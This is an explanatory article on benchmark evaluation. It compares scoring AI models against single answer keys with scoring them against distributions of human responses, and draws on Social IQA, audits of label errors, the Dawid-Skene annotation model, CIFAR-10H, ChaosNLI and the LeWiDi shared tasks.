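# Replacing Single Answer Keys with Human Response Distributions in AI Reasoning Benchmarks

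## Answer keys, human answers and what "human-like" means

A reasoning benchmark is a fixed set of questions, with a rule for marking the answers, that researchers use to compare AI systems. Most are multiple-choice tests in which one option per question, called the answer key or gold label, counts as correct. A system's score is the share of questions on which it picks that option. A single key suits arithmetic, but many benchmarks test judgments about social situations, morality, humour or ambiguous language, and people often choose different options on such questions or find several of them partly right. Some researchers in language technology and cognitive science therefore want to mark AI systems on these questions against the answers of a group of people, using either the number who chose each option or how strongly each person believed it.

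### How a multiple-choice benchmark works

Social IQA, a test of common sense about social life, is a typical case. Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) built its 37,588 questions with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers turned a stock event, such as someone spilling something on the floor, into a short story about a named person, then wrote a question with two right answers. They also wrote wrong answers that resembled the right ones in topic, length and style. Other wrong answers were taken from the right answers to a different question about the same story. For example, "have slippery hands" is a sensible answer to a question about what came before Alex spilled the food, so it can serve as a wrong answer to a question about what Alex will want to do next.

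Each finished question has one right option and two wrong ones. Sap and colleagues had three workers answer it, and added a second round of five workers for the questions used to evaluate systems. The majority's choice became the key, and the team threw out questions without a majority.

Other benchmarks get their keys differently. An expert who sets a mathematics problem supplies its answer. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) reports that the key in CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of general common sense, rests on a second person's approval of the finished question. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the key is the digit the writer meant, even if later readers see a different one. Social IQA's key summarizes what a few workers thought, with no outside fact of this kind to check it against.

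The evaluator also has to get an answer out of the model. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, set out the usual ways of using those probabilities. Under the cloze formulation the model receives the question without the options, and the evaluator scores the text of each option separately:

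score of an option = sum of log P(token | question, earlier tokens of that option)

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Every extra token lowers the sum of log-probabilities, which puts longer options at a disadvantage. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of characters in the option. Another correction subtracts the log-probability that the model gives the option without the question, which removes the advantage of common phrases.

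In the multiple-choice formulation, the model receives all the options, each with a letter, and its answer is the letter with the highest probability. The order of the options can affect the result, so *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) ran its lettered questions once in the published order and once in reverse. When evaluators can't access a model's probabilities, as with many commercial systems, they read the answer from the model's written output. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, used option probabilities for open-weight models and generated text for closed ones.

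With any of these methods, a question scores 1 if the model's answer matches the key and 0 if it does not, and accuracy is the average of these scores. Qian and colleagues point out that a model whose probability for the correct option rises steadily during training gets no credit until that option becomes the most probable. They also study a smoother metric, the probability that the model puts on the keyed option relative to the others. This metric accounts for the model's uncertainty but not people's, because the target is still one option and a model scores best by being completely confident in it.

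### What disappears when several answers become one

A 3–2 split among five workers produces the same answer key as a 5–0 vote, and the public version of Social IQA does not show which occurred. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "social_i_qa"* lists a context, a question, three answers and one label for each item, but no vote counts. The published set also omits the questions on which the workers reached no majority, so it makes people look more united than they were on the questions as first written.

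According to the growing literature summarised in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), reducing repeated judgments to a majority label can discard meaningful structure. Recording the size of the majority recovers only part of that structure. If 60% of people choose the first of five options, the other 40% might all choose the second, or they might be spread across the remaining four. *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) makes this objection to measuring disagreement by the majority's share alone. Recording the share of respondents who chose each option solves this problem.

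### One question, scored four ways

In one Social IQA question, Robin rushes to the gate but misses his flight, and Cameron picks him up from the airport. What will happen to Robin? The options are (A) be in a car, (B) pick up their friend and (C) be on a plane. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) use this question in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* to illustrate how they collected human ratings, but they don't give its key. I assume here that the key is A. Option B looks like one of the switched answers, since it would be right if the question were about Cameron.

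Ying and colleagues gave participants a slider for each option, running from 1 (definitely disagree) to 100 (definitely agree). The table uses invented figures to show how five people might have answered.

| Person (invented) | A: be in a car | B: pick up their friend | C: be on a plane | Highest-rated option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90 | 30 | 10 | A |
| Tom | 95 | 5 | 60 | A |
| Ines | 70 | 5 | 65 | A |
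| Omar | 60 | 75 | 5 | B |
| Jo | 100 | 1 | 1 | A |
| Mean | 83 | 23 | 28 | |

**Scoring by the key.** A model that answers A gets 1, and a model that answers B or C gets 0. The five people's answers don't affect the score, although a majority vote among them would have produced the same key. This kind of key is a hard label, meaning that it gives a single option and doesn't record doubt or degree.

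**Scoring by vote shares.** If each person votes only for the option they rated highest, A gets 80% of the votes, B gets 20% and C gets none. These shares are the population response distribution. A model that puts 80% of its weight on A and 20% on B matches people better than a model that is certain of A, though both would get full marks under the answer key. Omar's vote is wrong according to the key, but it is now part of the target. He may have mixed up Robin and Cameron, and whether answers like his belong in the target is a main point of dispute.

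**Scoring by one person's sliders.** Tom rates A at 95 and C at 60. Perhaps he expects Robin to ride home in Cameron's car and catch a later flight, in which case the two options do not exclude each other. If Tom could only vote for one option, his answer would look the same as that of Jo, who rejects everything but A. Tom's three slider positions are graded ratings that add up to 160, so they are not probabilities. A belief distribution, meaning one person's probabilities over the options, has to add up to one. Converting slider ratings into such a distribution requires further assumptions.

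The fifteen slider ratings show some support for option C that the votes miss. Nobody voted for C, but its mean rating is 28, higher than the 23 for option B, which did get a vote. Two of the five people leaned towards agreeing with C but agreed with A more. The mean isn't enough by itself either, because it hides how the ratings are spread. B's 23 comes from one rating of 75 and four of 30 or below.

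Palta and colleagues collected similar real data for another Social IQA question, about how Ash will feel after passing a test on the second attempt. On a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), the mean rating was 4.8 for "proud", 4.2 for "relieved" and 3.6 for "accomplished". The highest-rated option, "proud", was not the published key. Most of the people who rated each option found it at least plausible, which a single key cannot show. No rater saw more than one option of the same question, so the ratings show the group's view of each option but not how any one person divided their belief among the three.

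A soft label replaces a single option with a set of weights over the options, adding up to one. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio, 2026) explains that researchers produce soft labels either by pooling one vote from each of many people or by asking people to state how likely each label is. The two methods can produce the same numbers with different meanings.

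### Disagreement between people and doubt within one person

Suppose two rooms each hold ten people who are considering only options A and B of the Robin question. In the first room, five people are certain of A and five are certain of B. In the second, everyone thinks A and B are equally likely. The average belief in A is 50% in both rooms. A vote would not reliably tell the rooms apart either, because the people in the second room would have to guess and may well split about evenly.

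The difference shows up only if someone records each person's probability. Write pᵢ for the probability that person i gives to A, and p̄ for the average over the room. Then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side of the equation is the total spread of the averaged distribution. On the right, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) measures how unsure each person is, and the variance of pᵢ measures how much people differ from one another. The total is 0.25 in both rooms, but it comes entirely from disagreement where people are certain and split (0 + 0.25) and entirely from individual doubt where everyone is undecided (0.25 + 0). If five people give A a probability of 80% and five give it 20%, the average is again 50%, and the total is made up of 0.16 from doubt and 0.09 from disagreement.

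Vote shares can also overstate how certain people are. If ten people are each 55% sure of A, they will all vote for A, and the unanimous vote will look like perfect certainty.

Economists met this problem decades ago in surveys of forecasters. Zarnowitz and Lambros, in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, argued that uncertainty is the width of the probability distribution each forecaster has in mind. They objected to the common practice of measuring it by the scatter of experts' predictions, which shows only how far forecasters agree. Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*, follows the same principle with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who report probabilities for ranges of inflation. He computes each forecaster's spread and then averages.

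Ying and colleagues give the example of The Dress, a photograph of a dress that some people see as white and gold and others as blue and black. Averaging the answers makes viewers seem very uncertain about the colour, but individual viewers are adamant.

A soft label can also mix individual doubt with disagreement between people. Pavlovic and colleagues showed images of digits to 480 people, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit from 0 to 9. Someone who says "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes half a vote to each under one of their weighting schemes, and two-thirds of a vote to 4 and one-third to 9 under the other. The researchers then average these individual distributions into one label per image. A label with equal weight on 4 and 9 could come from people who were each unsure, or from two groups who were each confident in a different digit. Telling these apart requires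 the individual answers. The researchers also compute separate measures of doubt, including the share of people who were unsure at least once about an image.

### Human-level and human-like

To measure human accuracy on Social IQA, Sap and colleagues gave 900 development and 900 test questions to new workers, three per question. The workers matched the key 87% of the time on the development set and 84% on the test set, compared with 33% for guessing. A model that scores 84% on the test set is human-level on that test in the sense that it is as accurate as people.

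A model with human-level accuracy need not be human-like, meaning similar to people in its answers, errors, doubts and spread of responses. It could reach 84% while failing questions that almost everyone gets right and solving ones that people find hard. A model with a perfect score would be better than human-level, but less like people on questions where their answers differ from the key.

On some questions, a model's answers can be compared with human answers but not with an answer key. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CogGym*, assembled 258 published psychology experiments to compare models with the people who took part. Many of the tasks have no objectively correct answer, such as judging who is to blame when several people contributed to a bad outcome. Researchers can't compute a model's accuracy on such a task, but they can still check whether it assigns blame as people do.

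"Human-like" here describes a model's behaviour, not the process that produces it. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up every reply in an enormous table, and so could answer exactly as a person would without reasoning. Matching people's response distributions therefore would not show that a model thinks as they do, or has beliefs or doubts of its own.

Researchers hold three positions on what to score against. Some would keep the single key because its scores, in the words of Palta and colleagues, "are easy to compute and understand". An older statistical tradition supports this position. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) traces it to Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 treated disagreement among annotators as a nuisance to remove when estimating the true label. Others would score against the population response distribution, arguing, as *Distributions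 In, Distributions Out* (2025) does, that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity in what they are judging. A third group would record each person's graded belief, because vote shares do not show how sure each individual is. Ying and colleagues recommend collecting both the spread across people and the gradations within each person.

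## The case for keeping a single answer key

Many questions have an answer that is right no matter how many people get it wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, give an example from a test of common sense. Somebody can't find a spoon, stirs their coffee with a pen and regrets it because "it got full of ink". The question is what "it" refers to. The answer is the coffee, but most of the leading models of January 2025 chose the pen. A person reading in a hurry might make the same mistake. If a third of people did, supporters of a single key would attribute it to hasty reading and still give a model no credit for choosing the pen.

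A single key also makes scores easy to compute and reproduce. Two laboratories with the same key and the same model answers will get the same accuracy. To score a model against a group of people, they would have to decide whom to ask and how to measure the distance between the people's answers and the model's, and they could reasonably decide differently. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions built on the single-key principle. It required unambiguous questions that a computer could mark, and it banned subjective ones.

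Annotators and question writers make mistakes, so some published keys are wrong. On this view, the remedy is a better key.

### Estimating the truth from unreliable answers

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, devised an alternative for patient records, where several doctors may question the same patient and record different answers. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, apply the model to language data. The model assumes that every question has one true answer, which nobody observes directly. Each annotator has an error table, and each row gives the probabilities of their answers when a given option is true. For example, if a doctor misses a symptom in one in five patients who have it but never reports it in anyone else, the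 doctor's rows are (0.8, 0.2) for patients with the symptom and (0, 1) for patients without it.

Anyone who knew the error tables could calculate the probability of each possible truth with Bayes' rule:

P(option k is true | all answers) ∝ πₖ × product over annotators of P(this annotator's answer | k is true)

Here πₖ is the share of questions on which option k is true. Take a question with two equally likely options, A and B. One annotator, who is right 90% of the time, says A. Two others, who are each right 60% of the time, say B. Then

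odds for A = (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 9 × 4/9 = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean that A has a probability of 0.8, although a majority vote would have made B the key. The odds also depend on how often each option is the true answer. If B were the true answer four times as often as A, the odds would fall to 1 to 1 and the two options would be equally likely.

In practice nobody knows the 90% and the 60% in advance. Dawid and Skene estimate the error tables and the true answers together, with a procedure called expectation–maximisation (EM). In the version that *Finding the Ground-Truth from Multiple Labellers* (2021) describes, it starts from a majority vote:

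1. Take the majority's choice on each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the current guess, and fill in that person's error table. Count how often each option appears to be true.
3. Put these figures into the formula above to get new probabilities for the true answer to every question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing. An option with a probability of 0.8 now counts as 0.8 of a question when the tables are filled in.

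The procedure gives more weight to annotators whose answers usually fit the emerging consensus, but it can also use answers from people who are often wrong. In a two-option task, someone who always picks the wrong option is as informative as someone who is always right, because their table shows the pattern. Answers given without regard to the question have no effect on the result.

The method can work well when questions have a correct answer. *BayesPath* (2026) applied an adapted version to an AI system that voted several times on each tissue slide. Without using any correct labels, the procedure found the system's main errors, such as labeling heart tissue as muscle. The researchers could confirm this because they knew which tissue each slide showed.

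Passonneau and Carpenter had no such outside check when they asked online workers which dictionary sense of a word fitted each sentence. They collected up to 25 answers per sentence for 45 words. For 42 of the words, the model assigned a probability above 0.99 to at least 80% of the labels it inferred. Each finished label cost 33 cents. Labels from trained students cost 70 cents each, and most rested on one person's judgment. The probabilities are only as good as the model's assumptions, but a benchmark's makers can use them to decide which keys deserve another look.

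### Checking and correcting published keys

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and five online workers reviewed each flagged example that was checked. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% across the ten collections and was about 6% in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Correcting or removing the errors did not change the ranking of models.

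Some algebra shows how rankings can survive bad keys. Let ρ be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the other questions, and q the probability that it matches a wrong key. Then

measured accuracy = (1 − ρ)a + ρq

If two models match the wrong keys equally often, those errors shrink the gap between their scores but leave the better model ahead. With 10% wrong keys, a ten-point gap becomes a nine-point gap. But Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models reproduced the faulty labels more often than smaller ones, so a test with more errors could put the worse model ahead.

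Vendrow and colleagues went further and tried to produce "platinum" benchmarks, clean enough that a model could get a perfect score. They gave several models questions from fifteen existing benchmarks and inspected every question that any model missed. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. The table gives three of their results, with errors averaged over the models they tested.

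| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Keys corrected | Average errors before | Average errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| Winograd WSC (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

About three-quarters of the apparent model errors on SVAMP came from faults in the benchmark. On Winograd WSC, which includes the coffee question, nearly all of the apparent errors were real mistakes by the models. The number of faulty questions is a lower bound, because the team did not inspect questions on which every model agreed with the key.

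Separate audits of school mathematics questions agree closely, as one would expect if the questions have true answers. Vendrow and colleagues checked high-school questions, including 100 that experts had already reviewed for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024). The two sets of annotations differed on one question, where an expert in the earlier project had accidentally replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

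Auditors agree less about Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse, which develops AI for science, titled its July 2025 audit *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong*. Phan and colleagues reported expert disagreement of 18% on a health-related subset, or 25% if a single dissenting expert counted as disagreement. The error rate therefore depends partly on how much dissent it takes to call a key wrong.

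*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked the whole benchmark, accepting 668 questions unchanged, repairing 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. After the repairs, most models gained about 8 to 10 points overall. On the text questions whose wording or answer needed repair, the gains were 30 to 40 points, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14% to 52%. The overall order of the seven models in the paper's results table still stayed the same, except that the repairs broke one tie.

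Rankings were similarly stable in *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical questions. An AI auditor judged 612 answer keys without seeing the answers of the twelve models being tested. Removing the 125 questions it faulted raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and changed the order of only two models, which had been tied.

Physics benchmarks changed more. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review six of them. After the review, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, but the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, so the two scores are not directly comparable. A condensed matter theory benchmark offers a better comparison because the experts kept 49 of its 50 questions, repairing 29 of them. The same model's score on that benchmark rose from 61.0% to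 87.2%.

On PHYBench, another of the six, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last of three models to first. Much of the problem was the automatic grader, which gave no credit for P/(3√6) when the key had the equivalent √6P/18. But Ansari and colleagues looked for faults on this benchmark only among questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Removing faulty questions from that group favours GPT-5.6-Sol over models that failed on different questions, so the new ranking is weaker evidence than the higher scores.

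Good keys also take more work to produce than the ease of scoring suggests. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), language models rewrote flawed questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, and an automatic checker found new flaws in 56–68% of the revised questions. Mistakes are easier to catch before release. The mathematicians who wrote questions for *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) had to write out full solutions, and several found that their original answer was wrong.

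### Removing questions that have no clear answer

Some questions have no correct answer because they are badly written. One GSM8K problem begins with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls", so Vendrow and colleagues removed it. Recording the spread of a hundred people's answers would mostly measure how people cope with a misprint. Supporters of a single key can argue that disagreement over many ambiguous questions also comes from bad writing, which an editor should deal with.

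An editor can sometimes fix an ambiguous question by adding the missing information. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) discusses a question from Humanity's Last Exam about how long a material lasts under repeated stress. The solution requires a maximum number of cycles, which the question doesn't give. The key assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. Stating the number in the question would leave one right answer, so there would be no need to survey engineers.

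Vendrow and colleagues removed every badly written question they found, because many had no simple fix. In the fourteen benchmarks for which they report both figures, they removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected 26 keys. Removal does little harm when a benchmark has plenty of other questions testing the same skill, but it is a bigger problem when the ambiguous questions have something in common.

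Northcutt and colleagues checked a set of movie reviews, each labelled positive or negative. The checkers rejected 725 of the original labels, but for 552 of those reviews no majority agreed on a replacement. The team excluded such cases when it calculated corrected accuracy. This avoids penalising a model for a doubtful label, but it also leaves out reviews that people find hard to classify, which readers still have to interpret.

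Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts could check the results. They put questions from fields with more subjective conventions in the uncertain group. This boundary is sensible for a science exam, but a test of how people assign blame would lose much of its subject if its makers kept only the cases everyone agreed on.

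### What the error model assumes

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that each question has exactly one true answer among the options and that annotators err independently given that answer. If the two people who said B in the worked example shared a misconception and always answered alike, their answers would provide one piece of evidence instead of two, and the odds for A would be 9 × 4/6 = 6 instead of 4.

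*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that the errors of 32 language-model annotators overlapped so much on three language-inference tasks that the panel was worth only about two independent votes.

The basic model also applies each annotator's error table unchanged to every question. Passonneau and Carpenter left out question difficulty to keep their model simple, but acknowledged that including it would be more realistic. Researchers can extend the model to include difficulty or correlated errors, but the extended model still assumes that each question has one correct answer.

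That assumption causes problems when people consistently read a question in different ways. Suppose ten people answer 100 two-option questions and agree on 80 of them. On the other 20, six people always follow one reasonable reading and four follow another. The procedure starts from the majority vote, so it estimates that the six are right 100% of the time and the four are right 80% of the time. These estimates give the majority's answer to each disputed question a probability of 1, and further rounds change nothing. The procedure outputs 100 confident keys and a 20% error rate for each of the four people, with no indication that 20 of the questions had a second reasonable reading.

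In Passonneau and Carpenter's data for the verb "meet", the trained annotator chose the sense of satisfying a need in 19% of cases where the largest group of online workers chose the sense of satisfying a condition. A later edition of the dictionary dropped the workers' preferred sense. The two definitions may have been too close to separate, but the model had to treat one as true and the other as a mistake.

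More annotators would make the estimate of each person's departures from the inferred key more precise, but the model still could not represent two acceptable answers. Li and colleagues avoid assuming a single correct answer by using the human label distribution as the target, which preserves a 60–40 split between two answers.

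## The case for scoring against the spread of answers in a population

Careful annotators still disagree on some well-written benchmark questions. Supporters of population scoring hold that a model can still be right or wrong about how many people give each answer to these questions. If people split 60–40, a model that predicts this split has learned something true about them. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) traces this view in language technology to a 2015 paper by Aroyo and Welty, who showed that annotators can disagree because they interpret the same text differently.

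Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, compare scoring against a single key to marking a school exam. An exam measures students against settled knowledge, so it can prescribe the right answer. But the meaning of an everyday sentence depends on context and background knowledge, which readers fill in differently. A test of how people understand language should therefore describe how readers interpret sentences, including where they disagree.

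A second argument is that majority votes erase minority views. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Uma and colleagues, 2023) describes a collection of 1,120 English tweets about Brexit and immigration. Three Muslim immigrants living in the UK and a control group of three other people judged whether each tweet was hate speech. On some tweets the two groups disagreed completely, and each time the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group did not. These votes were tied 3–3, and the organisers picked the key for tied items at random. If the control group had included one more person who agreed with it, the immigrants would have lost all of these votes, and the key would not have reflected their view on any of these tweets.

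### From votes to a soft label

The simplest soft labels are vote shares:

pᵢ = nᵢ / N

Here nᵢ is the number of people who chose option i, and N is the number who answered. Two of the six annotators judged a tweet that called refugees an invasion of soldiers to be hateful, so the tweet's soft label is 2/6 = 0.33 for hate and 0.67 for no hate.

Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, the formula does not estimate who is reliable, so careless answers become part of the target. It also discards the record of who gave each answer. A benchmark that publishes only the shares for the Brexit tweets would show an even split on the tied ones, and nobody could tell that people's answers differed by group.

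A usable benchmark has to include the individual answers, with an anonymous number for each person, so that other researchers can recalculate the shares for part of the group or check whether the same few people always dissent. Leonardelli and colleagues released their data in this form, with the individual answers alongside the soft and hard labels. Researchers also need to know who answered, because the shares describe those people and may not hold for others.

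The exact wording of a question matters too. Nie and colleagues asked workers whether a statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, and told anyone who felt uncertain to choose the best category. An "unsure" button would probably have produced a different spread of answers from the same people. A model given a reworded question is therefore answering a different question from the one the workers answered.

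### CIFAR-10H: soft labels for images

An early large collection of this kind came from image recognition. CIFAR-10 is a set of colour photographs, 32 pixels on each side, each showing one of ten things, such as a cat, dog, ship or truck. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected human answers for all 10,000 of its test images and named the result CIFAR-10H.

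The researchers recruited 2,571 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person sorted 200 images, 20 from each category, by clicking one of ten labels. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers removed the 14 people who scored below 75%. The remaining 2,557 people supplied 511,400 answers, about 51 per image. The images' low resolution helped produce disagreement, because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. Even so, about 30% of the images accounted for most of the uncertainty.

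Unlike the Brexit tweets, these photographs have a right answer, so a person who takes a cat for a dog has made a mistake. Peterson and colleagues argue that the mistake is still informative because it shows that this particular cat looks somewhat like a dog. A network whose second guess is "dog" gets the same accuracy score as one whose second guess is "truck".

To test whether this information is useful, the team trained eight neural network designs on the images, once with the ordinary key and once with the human shares. Training on the shares penalized a network least when its probabilities equalled them, so it did not push the network toward certainty where people were uncertain. The team then tested the networks on other images, using the ordinary key. On 50,000 more CIFAR-10 images, average accuracy was 83.5% for networks trained on the key and 84.5% for those trained on the shares.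 On a harder set, which included zebras under "horse" and gazelles under "deer", the averages were 49.4% and 51.4%. The networks trained on the shares were also much less confident when they were wrong, and only slightly less confident when they were right.

To test whether any softening of the labels would have the same effect, the researchers also tried giving every image in a category the same averaged human label, and a standard technique that blends pairs of images and their labels. Neither brought the networks as close to people's answers on new images as using each image's own human labels did. People's responses to a single image evidently contain information that category averages lack.

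The claim in the paper's title that human uncertainty makes classification more robust needs some qualification. When the team altered images slightly to fool the networks, training on human response shares improved accuracy in five of the eight network designs but lowered it in two. A stronger attack reduced accuracy to 1% or less with or without this training.

*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) later found a drawback to soft labels in systems trained to detect sexism in comments written in several Arabic dialects. Training on soft labels moved predictions closer to the annotators' labels on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones, and the systems marked too many comments as contested. Agreement with the majority key did not clearly change. An average over all comments would hide this difference, so a benchmark that uses soft labels should report contested and unanimous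 items separately.

Better training supports a change in scoring only indirectly. Peterson and colleagues measured the gains in accuracy with the ordinary key, so someone who wants to keep that key can still use soft labels to score higher on it. The more direct evidence for scoring against people is that the more accurate networks were not always more similar to people. Among the networks trained only on the key, the most advanced design was not among the three whose probabilities best fitted the human answers.

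### ChaosNLI: a hundred answers per question

Nie and colleagues applied the approach to natural language inference (NLI), a standard test of language understanding. The system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The team collected 100 new answers for each of 4,645 published items and called the collection ChaosNLI.

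| Source | Items | How the team chose them | Basis of the old key | New majority differs from old key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (everyday scenes) | 1,514 | Only three of five original annotators agreed with the key | Five answers | 25.0% |
| MNLI (many kinds of text) | 1,599 | Only three of five original annotators agreed with the key | Five answers | 31.8% |
| αNLI (which of two events better explains an outcome) | 1,532 | The whole development set | One answer | 10.6% |

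The high rates for SNLI and MNLI apply to items chosen because people had disagreed about them. The changed items make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MNLI one. A pilot also collected 50 new answers for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. These answers still varied somewhat, though much less than those for the contested items.

In one of the contested SNLI items, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. The original annotators voted 3–2 that it does, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. In another item, a person is gliding with a huge parachute, and the second sentence describes the person as "falling to safety". Here 50 of the new annotators judged that the second sentence follows and 50 chose neutral. The extra votes produced a better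 key for the headphones item, which supporters of a single key can accept, but they did not help with the parachute item because they split evenly.

Quality control is difficult when collecting answers like these, because researchers usually spot careless annotators by their disagreement with others, and here they want to measure that disagreement. Nie and colleagues instead used a separate set of easy items on which more than 95% of 50 people had agreed. New workers had to answer five of these correctly, then get at least 75% right on 10 to 12 more. After that, about one in ten items was another check, and the team blocked anyone who fell below 75% or missed four in a row. About 40% of workers failed the entry test for the SNLI and MNLI items.

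Such checks remove people who click at random. They may also remove a few who read plain sentences in an unusual way, so the shares describe workers who agree with most others on easy cases. That seems acceptable, since without the checks a 20% minority might consist largely of people who had not read the question.

The models in the paper, among them BERT and RoBERTa, are now outdated, but their scores show what a single answer key measures on contested items. Accuracy was about 90% on the items where people agreed most and about 50% on those where they agreed least. In the lowest-agreement group, most models scored under 60%, and some did worse than the chance baseline. Part of this drop occurs because a few votes decide the key when people split almost evenly, so even a model that understands both readings perfectly has to guess which one got more votes. Most of the remaining errors on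 these benchmarks were on low-agreement items, so researchers who kept trying to raise accuracy were partly trying to predict the outcome of close votes.

Scoring against the human shares gives a model a target it can meet even when people split evenly on an item. Nie and colleagues compared each model's probabilities with those shares on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 is the greatest possible distance. To get a reference point, they collected another 100 answers from new people on each of 200 items per source. The two groups' shares were 0.04 to 0.07 apart. No model was closer than 0.21 to the human shares, and on the MNLI items every model was about as far from them as a baseline that gave each option the same probability.

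Accuracy did not predict how closely a model matched the spread of people's answers. On the MNLI items, the closest model had the second-lowest accuracy, but all the models were within about 0.01 of each other on the distance scale, too small a difference to rank them confidently. The large gap between every model and the second group of people is the more reliable result. It is also unsurprising, because these models had learned from single labels and were not designed to predict disagreement.

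### Making the distribution the task

*Distributed NLI* (Zhou, Nie and Bansal, 2021) made predicting the share of people who choose each answer a separate task. A system has to output a distribution close to the one a large population would produce, and its score is the average distance between the two over the test items, all of which have full human distributions. For training, the developer has many items with one label each but only a small set with full distributions, because collecting a hundred answers per item is expensive.

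The researchers tried several ways to get better distributions from existing models. They trained several copies of a network from different random starting points and averaged their probabilities. They also ran a single network many times with random parts switched off. They compared each variant to one person drawn from a population with diverse experiences. A third method used the small set of human distributions to adjust a finished network's confidence. All of these improved on the network's ordinary output, but the best results were still far from the human reference.

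Zhou and colleagues also explain why someone might want such a system. If software helps a jury or a university admissions office interpret a text, the people making the decision should know when readers would disagree about it. One item in their paper pairs "Look, there's a legend here" with "See, there is a well known hero here". Of 100 people, 57 thought the second sentence follows, 42 chose neutral and one saw a contradiction. A system that reports only the majority answer hides the fact that 43 people answered differently. To predict the split, it has to account for the fact that "legend" may or may not mean a well-known hero.

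The annotators gave no reasons for their answers, so that explanation of the split is the researchers' own. To see how much of the disagreement might be carelessness, the team read 100 MNLI items with all their answers and looked for answers that would be wrong in almost any situation. Four items had more than 10 such answers out of 100, and none had more than 16. By this estimate, carelessness cannot explain the 42 neutral answers in the legend example, though it could easily explain the single vote for contradiction.

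### Predicting the group or each person

In a shared task, several teams build systems for the same data, and the organisers score them on answers the teams have not seen. The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) series has run shared tasks on human label variation since 2021. Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) designed the first, *SemEval-2021 Task 12*, to give researchers a common way to test systems that learn from contradictory annotations. It covered language and images, and scored systems against both an answer key and the share of annotators who chose each answer. More than 100 groups downloaded the data, but few entered.

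The 2023 edition, which included the Brexit tweets and had about 30 teams, dealt only with subjective judgments such as whether a message is abusive or sexist. Its organisers could not assume that a true answer existed, so their main measure was how closely a system's predictions matched the share of people who chose each label. They reported scores against the majority label only as extra information.

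*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition of the LeWiDi shared task, which dropped scoring against a key altogether. Its four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, language inference and whether two questions are paraphrases. In Task A, systems predict a distribution of answers for each item, and in Task B, they predict each annotator's answer.

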